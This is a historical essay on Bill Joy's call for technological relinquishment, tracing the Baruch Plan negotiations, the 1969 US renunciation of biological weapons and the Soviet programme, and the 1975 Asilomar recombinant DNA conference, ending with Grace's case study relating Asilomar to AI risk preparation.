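# Bill Joy's call to relinquish dangerous technologies, and the precedents of Asilomar and the Baruch Plan

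## International control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1949

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the American computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), including intelligent machines, could make humans an endangered species. He worried most about destructive self-replication, in which man-made things copy themselves and do harm, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000). He proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge.

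People have cited precedents in arguing about relinquishment ever since Joy called for it. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, meaning that a body above national governments would own, license or inspect it. Joy regarded the plan's failure as a lost chance. In February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and replaced a moratorium (a temporary halt) on some gene-splicing experiments with safety rules, a precedent cited mainly by Joy's critics. Both episodes bear on how people give something up when they can't be sure of one another. With atomic energy, the trouble was partly verification, or how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, and partly who would have to give up what first.

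### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Governments promised international control before anyone knew how it would work. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly of them. By January 1946 a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission was being set up, and the United States had no proposal for it. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, knew the physics, and the other three were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. The consultants finished their work in a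 little over seven weeks.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began where most people did, with a plan to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban. They unanimously rejected it. Producing atomic power and making a bomb require many of the same steps, starting with uranium ore. If nations may mine ore and run reactors for peaceful purposes, an inspector at a legal plant must judge what its owners intend. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates out uranium 235, the explosive kind. Those inspectors would have to watch people as well as equipment, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. The consultants thought that able people would not want the job, and that it might attract the kind of men who had joined the prohibition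 squads. Inspectors also could not search intelligently for a factory that used a process they had never heard of.

The consultants gave more weight to a political objection. A country that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong motive to start a secret programme of its own. They believed that as long as rival nations ran the dangerous plants, fear would make any policing system fail, however ingenious its methods. They kept inspection in their scheme, but wanted to rely on it so little that a modest staff could carry it out.

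Uranium made control feasible because it is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also be used, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the reaction. Whoever controlled the uranium would therefore control every later step. Rich ores of both elements occur under special geological conditions. The consultants conceded that control would have been much harder if there had been a prospect of getting atomic energy from clay or iron, as some officials were then suggesting.

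The consultants next divided atomic activities into dangerous and safe. An activity was dangerous if it solved, or with small alterations could solve, one of a bomb-maker's main problems: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium 235, and building the weapon. Mining, refining, separation plants, plutonium reactors and research on explosives were all dangerous. Radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors were safe. Power stations were a marginal case. The consultants accepted them as safe if they ran on "denatured" fuel, plutonium or uranium 235 mixed with something that spoils it as an explosive and takes a sizeable plant to remove. They reckoned that a country that diverted the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it. They also noted that the safe stations could only burn fuel made in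 the dangerous plants, so about half of all atomic power would have to come from dangerous plants.

Denaturing was the most doubtful part of the proposal. Within two weeks of the report's publication on 28 March, questions about it had led General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, to convene a group of the project's scientists to consider how much safety it gave, according to a release in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The consultants themselves had warned that new methods might change which activities were safe and which were dangerous, and wanted someone to keep the distinction up to date.

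The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, do all the mining, run the separation plants and large reactors, hold the stockpiles, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do other atomic work under licence, using leased denatured fuel. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal whatever its owner said it was for, so inspectors would only have to find the mine, not prove its purpose. The inspectors would also be better at their job, since many would be the Authority's own engineers and geologists, who would visit laboratories partly to help with the work there. If the Authority had evidence of a hidden plant somewhere it had no right to enter, the consultants tentatively suggested that it go to a body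 such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let inspectors in.

The consultants did not think the Authority could forcibly stop a government from seizing the plants on its own soil, and they expected any United Nations guard to be a token. Their safeguard was to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one country seized those within its borders, its rivals would have equivalents within theirs. In the chapter reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they estimated that a year or more would pass after a seizure before the country had enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. The plan therefore did not guarantee against an atomic arms race, but it was meant to give other nations long warning of one and let them start on equal terms.

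Barnard and colleagues stressed how little they had settled about the transition from an American monopoly to international control. Control of raw materials had to come first. Control of production plants and explosives could follow on whatever timetable the nations negotiated, and the United States would disclose its secrets in matching steps. Acheson's committee guessed that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. In its covering letter, it added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or by any particular date. The consultants wrote that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway. They meant this to reassure Americans, but it was unlikely to reassure the Soviet Union.

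### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to several presidents, to present the plan. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' proposals, including the Authority, its control of uranium, its monopoly on weapons research and the distribution of its plants around the world. He relaxed the ownership requirement slightly, to "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and left open the exact arrangement for each kind of ore deposit. He also said that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

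Baruch's major addition was a demand that the treaty set penalties, as immediate and certain as possible, for illegally having a bomb or bomb material, seizing the Authority's plants, wilfully interfering with its work, or running dangerous projects without its licence. He mentioned the Nuremberg trials as a model for holding individuals responsible. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto a penalty, including one against itself. Baruch therefore proposed that no veto should protect a country that broke its agreements on atomic weapons.

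The consultants had estimated that a country seizing a plant would need a year or more to matter militarily, which reassured them because it gave other countries time to respond. Baruch similarly estimated that such a country might have a bomb in twelve months, perhaps much sooner with secret preparation, but he concluded that there was no time for debate. The consultants had pictured other nations arming themselves in reply, alone or together, whereas Baruch wanted the world to act as a court, which would have to reach a verdict before punishing a violator. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement under the earlier report depended on openness and cooperation rather than on immediate punishment. It is doubtful that a vote in New York would have stopped a great power that had already seized a reactor, because punishing it would have meant war, with or without a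 veto.

Baruch was more definite than the consultants about the American bombs. The United States would keep its bombs and know-how until a system of control was working effectively and the punishments were in place. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of the existing ones, and give the Authority the full know-how for producing atomic energy.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a draft convention that reversed the order and put disarmament first. The parties would promise never to make, store or use atomic weapons, and within three months of the convention's entry into force they would destroy all the weapons they had, finished or unfinished. Within six months each would pass laws to punish violators. The draft made no provision for inspectors. According to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a committee of the Commission at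 the end of July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could impose sanctions if necessary.

Nobody worked the American stages out in detail, so the table gives the order that the two governments' texts imply.

| Proposal and moment | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up |
|---|---|---|
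| Baruch Plan, during the talks | Information needed to follow the proposals | Nothing |
| Baruch Plan, early stages | Veto over punishment, control of its uranium, more technical information | Veto over punishment, control of its uranium, secrecy about where the uranium is |
| Baruch Plan, later stages | Control of its production plants | Any prospect of production plants of its own |
| Baruch Plan, once control works | Bomb-making and all existing bombs | Nothing further |
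| Soviet draft, on entry into force | The right to make, store or use bombs | The same right |
| Soviet draft, within three months | All existing bombs | Nothing, as it has none |

Each government was asking the other to go first in giving up what it most needed to keep. If the United States scrapped its bombs within three months and the Soviet Union then built some in secret, Americans would have no way to know. If the Soviet Union let foreign geologists survey its territory and handed over its uranium, it would lose both its secrecy and its chance of a bomb, while the United States kept an arsenal until somebody agreed that the controls were good enough. Dividing the exchange into stages helps only a little, because a government can't take back secrets or the locations of its mines once it has revealed them, though it can in principle rebuild a bomb it has dismantled.

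### The vote and the deadlock

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Most accounts date the vote to 30 December, but OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy, gives 31 December, perhaps because the letter sending the report to the Security Council bears that date. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Soviet delegate had stayed out of the drafting. Baruch resigned within days, and Truman wrote to him that the result was a tribute to the fairness of the proposal.

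Ten governments voted for a world body with control over uranium mines. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who studied these years for lessons about governing powerful technologies, found in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support. But the Soviet Union, the one country likely to build the next bomb, did not support it and could block it in the Security Council, so the vote did not settle whether the plan would be adopted.

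Baruch's December wording of the plan made a ban on producing, possessing and using atomic weapons an essential part of the system. Gromyko cabled this wording to Moscow, and the Wilson Center has a copy (1946). Baruch argued that a ban would not be enough by itself. According to OSTI, the Soviet Union abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, but more exactly, the Soviet government objected that the ban did not come first.

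In June 1947 the Soviet Union moved partway towards the American position by proposing an International Control Commission with its own inspectors. They would visit mines and plants periodically, check stocks and records, and make special inspections where they suspected a violation. But nations would keep their mines and plants, and the inspectors could only make recommendations to governments and to the Security Council. The American consultants had considered and dropped much the same arrangement in early 1946.

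Negotiations continued but made little progress. According to United Nations records, the Soviet side complained in June 1948 that after almost two years of the Commission's work there was still no convention banning the bomb. By then the United States wanted to suspend the Commission's work, and most of its members agreed. Dmitry Manuilsky of the Ukrainian Soviet Republic attacked the idea in the Security Council. On 29 August 1949, about four years after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, but the argument over control stayed the same. In November a delegate told the General Assembly that the Soviet proposal still amounted to a signed prohibition with no effective means of enforcing it, and complained that the Soviet representative was again quoting Acheson's covering letter of March 1946 out of context.

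### Explanations of the failure

Accounts that say a real chance for agreement was lost usually begin with Baruch, or a little before him. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, urged Truman to approach the Russians directly. Stimson wrote in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that whether they got the bomb in four years or twenty mattered less than whether they were willing partners when they did. He admitted that this meant gambling on their good faith. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), a repost of an essay from about fifty years after the events, argues that Cold War politics undid Stimson and Acheson's approach, which might well have produced an agreement. On this reading, Baruch added punishments and a fight over the veto to a scheme that depended on cooperation, which gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse.

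The veto clause probably made refusal easier, but it seems less likely to have been decisive. The complaint that the Americans would keep their bombs until late in the process applies almost as well to the consultants' plan, since the consultants and Acheson's committee had left open the date for giving them up and had stressed that the United States would be in a strong position if the plan broke down. The Soviet offer of 1947 left mines and plants under national ownership. Even if Baruch had never mentioned punishment or the veto, the two governments would still have disagreed about who should own uranium mines, which was the central issue in the plan's design.

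A related charge is that the United States was reluctant to give up its atomic monopoly. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, made it in October 1946, when he told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping that monopoly. The charge has some merit. The United States went on making bombs during the talks and tested two of them at Bikini atoll in July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech. Its army was demobilising fast, and OSTI describes a government that saw Soviet troops as a threat in Europe and would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. The final American concession depended on somebody judging those controls adequate. None of this shows that Washington would have broken a treaty it had signed, but because the Soviet Union refused the plan, it is not known whether the United States would have carried out the last stage.

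Espionage is the weakest explanation for why the talks failed. Soviet intelligence did seek atomic secrets, and the Cold War International History Project (1994) published the secret police's report to Stalin on its approach to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1945. Spying could have hurt the negotiations by souring American opinion, or by making the staged release of secrets worth less to a government that was already stealing them. The second effect is plausible, but the report on Bohr is not evidence of why Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan, and spying can speed up a bomb programme without affecting negotiations.

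The evidence about Stalin's own intentions is better. He launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examined cables between Stalin and Molotov from the last three months of 1946, which show them working on how the Soviet position looked. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, had warned Molotov that the position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Just over two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out control, and suggested adding inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed within two days, commenting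 only that inspection of arms reductions would be temporary and inspection of atomic energy permanent.

Holloway concludes that the care the Soviets took does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. It made sense for them to criticise the American plan and offer a coherent alternative, because this kept the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly while they developed their own bomb. Some forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up making a bomb, and said Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his.

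This seems the best single explanation, though it is less conclusive than it sounds. A government may build a weapon as insurance and still negotiate sincerely, and the change on inspection could have been a real concession as well as a tactic. Gromyko gave his account long after the events, and the half of it about Truman suited his own country. Historians can still disagree about whether a private offer on Stimson's lines, made before the two sides had taken public positions, would have received a different answer. The cables that Holloway used start more than a year after Stimson wrote. However, Stalin had already ordered the crash programme when Stimson sent Truman his memorandum, which counts against the idea that a chance was lost.

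## Renouncing biological weapons and pausing gene splicing

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return, a decision that Joy later praised. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and in February 1975 scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that most of that work could resume. The American government renounced weapons it had decided it could do without, while the biologists postponed experiments that many of them were eager to do.

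### The American decision of 1969

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued against biological weapons mainly because they were cheap. In the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he traced the idea to 1963, when he had a summer job at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland. A colonel showed him a building about seven storeys high, with fake windows, where the army made anthrax spores. Meselson asked why, and the colonel said that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason to stop, because a country that can afford a nuclear arsenal is better off if weapons that can destroy cities stay too expensive for almost everyone else.

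Meselson (1969), in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, set out the argument in more detail. The Geneva Protocol prohibited the first use of gas and germ weapons in war, but allowed countries to develop, make and retaliate with them. The United States had signed it but never ratified it. Meselson reckoned that a light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill people across several thousand square miles, and that germ weapons able to threaten a large city were much simpler and cheaper to acquire than nuclear ones. American nuclear forces could already destroy an enemy's population, so lethal germs added nothing to deterrence, and the main American interest was to keep other countries from getting them. He thought that American tests and factories had made other countries unsure of American intentions, and that a binding promise would strengthen the existing restraints.

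Meselson also saw no clear technical line between lethal germs and germs meant only to disable people. A disabling weapon might kill many people or hardly affect anyone, and the same factories could make lethal germs. A commander might still want disabling germs in an emergency, for instance to rescue a large American force trapped by unprotected enemy troops.

He explains convincingly why the United States could safely stop, but less convincingly why others would follow. Meselson, in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, thought that American conduct could have an important and possibly decisive effect on whether other countries took up such weapons. That may be true of a government that is undecided or wants an excuse. A poor country looking for a cheap way to threaten a city has much the same motive whatever the United States does, although it would have to do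 more of the research itself if American research ended.

Meselson had access to Nixon through his friend Henry Kissinger, whom Nixon had chosen as his national security adviser. Meselson told Statecraft that the two ran into each other at Boston airport, and that when Kissinger asked what to do about biological weapons, he offered to write some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. According to Meselson, Kissinger passed it to Nixon and said it made a big impression.

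On 25 November 1969, after a government review of more than six months, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, confine its biological research to defensive work such as immunisation, and dispose of its stocks (*Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, 1969, in the Public Papers of the Presidents). This went well beyond the promise about first use that Meselson's September paper had discussed. Nixon also gave a different reason, saying that the effects of biological weapons were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable, and that they might cause global epidemics. He didn't mention the risk that cheap weapons would spread.

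Nixon was less strict with chemical weapons, renouncing only their first use, so the United States could keep its nerve gas for retaliation. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) required officials to replace the term "chemical and biological warfare" with separate references to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme.

The announcement did not settle the status of toxins, which are poisons that living things make but that chemists can sometimes make too. Meselson recalled that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, the State Department wanted to give them up, and Kissinger's paper for the president favoured banning only those that came from living organisms. Nixon chose to give up all of them. Meselson had written a technical paper on the question, but he said Kissinger told him that only the section on the president's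 credibility had mattered to Nixon. In that section, Meselson had borrowed a newspaper's question about how a president could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism.

In the talks on the Baruch Plan, neither government would go first, because each wanted to keep something it thought vital. Nixon could renounce biological weapons first in 1969 because his government placed little value on them. He added that an enemy that ignored these restraints would not surprise the United States, since American intelligence would keep watching other countries, but this monitoring proved a poor safeguard.

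### A convention without inspectors

Governments had always negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to a US House committee, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union then agreed on a text. The text banned developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping and transferring biological weapons, but left out the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference.

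By then the Soviet Union was building what became the largest biological weapons programme in history. It had worked on such weapons since 1928, using germs found in nature. According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet government signed the convention. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran parts of the programme, as did Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants stood ready for wartime production and could have begun making agents by the thousand tons within a year of an order to start. By 1990 Soviet scientists had fully tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

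The new work depended on gene splicing. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the expansion largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with influence over the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose followers suppressed genetics until 1964. Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that the quickest way to get money for modern biology was to offer the leadership a weapon. He is said, perhaps wrongly, to have remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs but everybody would support one weapon. The official records of the decision remain secret, and Zilinskas relied heavily on scientists who were too junior to know about it directly. His account of the motives is plausible, but much of it is inference.

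Soviet officials acted as if Nixon's example had not persuaded them. American and foreign journalists watched the United States destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former weapons laboratories that the Americans were turning over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had briefed them that the American programme was continuing.

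The United States had given the Soviet government some reason to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises the book he wrote with Zilinskas, allows that it may have reinforced an existing belief. Leitenberg noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but these were written too late to be strong evidence about a decision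 made around 1971.

Western governments got solid evidence of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, defected to Britain. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October, Zilinskas to March. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow in the spring of 1990, in mid-March according to Leitenberg or on 15 May according to a book presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). Kanatjan Alibekov, a Biopreparat official who later emigrated and took the name Ken Alibek, brought the written denial to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov said he knew the denial was entirely false. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, also knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it to the American and British leaders.

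In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the programme had existed and had continued until March of that year. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* notes that its full size became known only through defections in 1989 and 1992. Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on arranging the visits, which ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Russian officials were again denying that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme.

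The Soviet case supports one part of Meselson's argument and counts against another. He had worried that other countries would copy American work, and the Soviet Union did. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American one whose design the United States had declassified. An earlier halt, or better secrecy, might have left Soviet scientists with more to work out for themselves. But neither American restraint nor a treaty that both countries had signed stopped the Soviet programme.

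Even so, the Soviet violation does not show that the United States was wrong to stop. Soviet biological weapons could not reach any of the mainland United States except Alaska, and American nuclear weapons could deter their use against Europe about as well as American biological weapons could have. It is harder to know whether the convention has kept other countries from acquiring such weapons, a question Meselson called very difficult when Statecraft put it to him.

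### The failed attempt to add inspection

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and site visits. The talks collapsed after the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said on 25 July 2001 that the United States could not support the draft even with changes, as Whitehair and Brugger describe in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. He said inspectors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty country's sites, and a government could hide a weapons programme at sites it did not have to declare. According to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he also said the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

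The United States was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol. Most of the others saw no point in continuing without the United States, and the delegates could not agree on a report on the session because they disagreed about whether to blame the Americans. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the previous administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in that administration, replied that it would have embraced the protocol. The talks might have failed anyway, because some governments were holding out for terms that would have weakened the convention.

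Meselson, who had been on the American delegation at an earlier meeting, blamed the drug makers' trade association for assuming that inspections would harm its members. After the talks collapsed, he asked Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, who told him that Merck would have welcomed inspections. Vagelos said that drug factories held few valuable secrets, because a drug's price has little to do with the cost of making it, but that he would not have let inspectors into research laboratories.

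This weakens the objection about trade secrets, but not the one about hidden sites. The American consultants of 1946 had planned to avoid much the same problem by putting all uranium mines under one authority. Biology has no equivalent of uranium mines to control, because dangerous germs occur in nature and many hospitals, vaccine makers and universities have good reasons to grow them.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

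While Soviet scientists were beginning to apply gene splicing to weapons, some of its inventors were worrying about accidents. Gene splicing joins pieces of DNA from different organisms to make what is called recombinant DNA. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the new molecule into living *E. coli* next. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan in a course taught by Robert Pollack, who telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed at first, but after talking to colleagues and friends he decided not to go ahead.

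Grace (2015) tells this story in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Gene splicing had been so laborious that few laboratories could have used it until the summer of 1973, when Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms. He was speaking at the Gordon Conference, a scientific meeting, and people there saw the danger at once. They voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into it, and by a smaller majority to publish their letter. The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, signed the letter, which appeared in *Science* that September.

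The Academy set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 its members published a letter asking scientists around the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two kinds of experiment until the hazards were better understood or could be contained. One kind would give bacteria new genes for resisting antibiotics or making toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans for a third kind, which used other animal DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider drawing up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

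Nobody enforced the moratorium, and some biologists disliked it, but Grace found that it was universally observed. This was possible because the restrictions were modest. The committee had kept the list of deferred experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, and a meeting to reconsider the matter was only months away.

### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, including 52 scientists from outside the United States, 16 journalists and four lawyers. They had little evidence about how dangerous gene splicing was. The organisers expected no consensus and planned to issue recommendations in their own name without a vote, but the participants insisted on voting and supported the recommendations overwhelmingly. Those who voted against included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter,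 and Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of gene splicing. Cohen said later that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak, so the vote may have made the meeting look more united than it was.

The conference ended the pause. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) reported agreement that most of the work should continue with suitable safeguards. It recommended that scientists plan containment as part of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment meant equipment, rooms and procedures that kept organisms in. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, and vectors (the small pieces of DNA or viruses that carry new genes into a cell) that could not spread to other hosts. The organisers combined the two in four levels of containment.

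| Level | Kind of experiment | Main physical measures | Hosts and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Small hazards that scientists can assess accurately | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seem unlikely to be more harmful than the originals | No pipetting by mouth, entry for staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, with safer ones to follow |
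| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Gloves for infectious material, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that draws air inwards | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Possibly severe disease or disruption | Air locks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

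Suppose a biologist in 1975 wanted to cut up monkey DNA at random and copy the pieces in bacteria. The organisers thought that DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, and the biologist would not know whether any of the pieces held one. The work therefore required a moderate-level laboratory and a combination of bacterium and vector shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. The biologist might have had to wait for the bacterium, because scientists were still developing suitable strains when the conference met.

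The rules became less strict as biologists learned more about a piece of DNA. If tests later showed what a particular piece of monkey DNA was, the biologist could use ordinary vectors in the same laboratory, and move to a low-risk laboratory as safer vectors appeared. A purified piece that had a known function and seemed harmless could go straight to a low-risk laboratory with existing vectors. Random pieces of frog DNA would have needed only a low-risk laboratory from the start, with the safest host and vector available, unless the frog made something known to be dangerous.

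The organisers said that nobody should yet copy DNA from highly dangerous germs, copy toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria whose new genes might make harmful products. These bans applied only to the methods and laboratories of the time.

An NIH committee met immediately after the conference and adopted the conference's recommendations as temporary guidelines. The committee's own first draft, in July 1975, drew many letters of complaint, and most of the letter writers thought it was too lax. In December the committee went through three competing versions line by line and voted on each item. The NIH issued the final guidelines in June 1976. Scientists had to follow them to receive NIH money, which supported most of the field. Companies did not have to follow them, but David Baltimore, one of the conference's organisers, told Grace that everyone in industry did.

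The rules were soon relaxed. Biologists made huge numbers of recombinant organisms over the next few years without serious harm, and the NIH revised the guidelines nearly 30 times. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them. But George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that every experiment still needed approval. Grace judged that by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on research.

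### What Asilomar left out, and what helped it

Baltimore told the opening session that the conference would not discuss the use of gene splicing for weapons or for altering human beings. Berg later explained that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and that they preferred to deal with the immediate problem rather than also take on the ethics of future medicine. One working group nevertheless warned about military uses and recommended banning them by treaty. Governments had already signed such a treaty, and the Soviet Union was breaking it. The conference had therefore excluded the most dangerous use of the new technique from discussion, although biologists in California could probably have done little about a programme that the Soviet government was hiding.

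The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that the Asilomar participants looked mainly at experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. Critics also objected that the meeting included few experts on public health or the environment, and hardly anyone to speak for the people who would bear the risk of an accident. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, later banned the research for a time and set up a review board made up mostly of nonscientists.

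Fifty years later, in February 2025, scientists, ethicists and security specialists returned to Asilomar for a conference called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. The programme included artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and biological weapons, which was one of the topics Baltimore had excluded in 1975.

Berg and Baltimore both thought the meeting succeeded because its scope was narrow. Biologists had the expertise to settle how to contain a bacterium, but they had no special authority on whether anyone should alter human genes. It also helped that the field was small, many of its leaders knew one another, and most researchers depended on the same funder. A few companies took part in the discussions, but large profits were not yet at stake. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today, because competition and commercial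 pressure are stronger.

Fear of liability and of outside regulation also helped bring the scientists to agreement. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking to speak, explained who might be liable if an experiment hurt someone. The session alarmed the scientists, and Grace counts it among the reasons they agreed on rules the next day. Many also expected Congress to regulate the field if they did not do it themselves. Lewis (2009), who proposed a similar conference for nanotechnology, thought Asilomar had helped convince Congress that scientists could govern themselves. The result suited the biologists, who had written the rules themselves and got a system that the NIH could relax quickly. If the danger had been greater, the same wish to keep outsiders away could have led them to overstate their control over it.

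### Grace's case study

Grace wanted to know whether efforts to prepare for the risks of AI were of a kind that never works. After a conversation with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, she chose six features that seemed to make those efforts unpromising. The danger is new, few eminent scientists worry about it, the reasons for expecting it are complicated, the remedies have few other uses, people get little feedback on whether they are succeeding, and they start 15 years or more ahead of the danger. She then checked whether Asilomar shared these features, using histories, documents from the time, and her own interviews with Berg, Baltimore and Church.

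She found that Asilomar had several of the features. The organisms were new, though perhaps less new than the problems of AI, and the arguments about them were speculative. A mistake could have been too destructive to learn from. Apart from improving general laboratory safety, which had been poor, most of the precautions were useful only if the danger was real. But many leading biologists were worried, and several of them led the effort. Also, nobody at Asilomar appeared to be preparing for dangers 15 years off. Baltimore said that they were fully occupied with experiments that were already possible.

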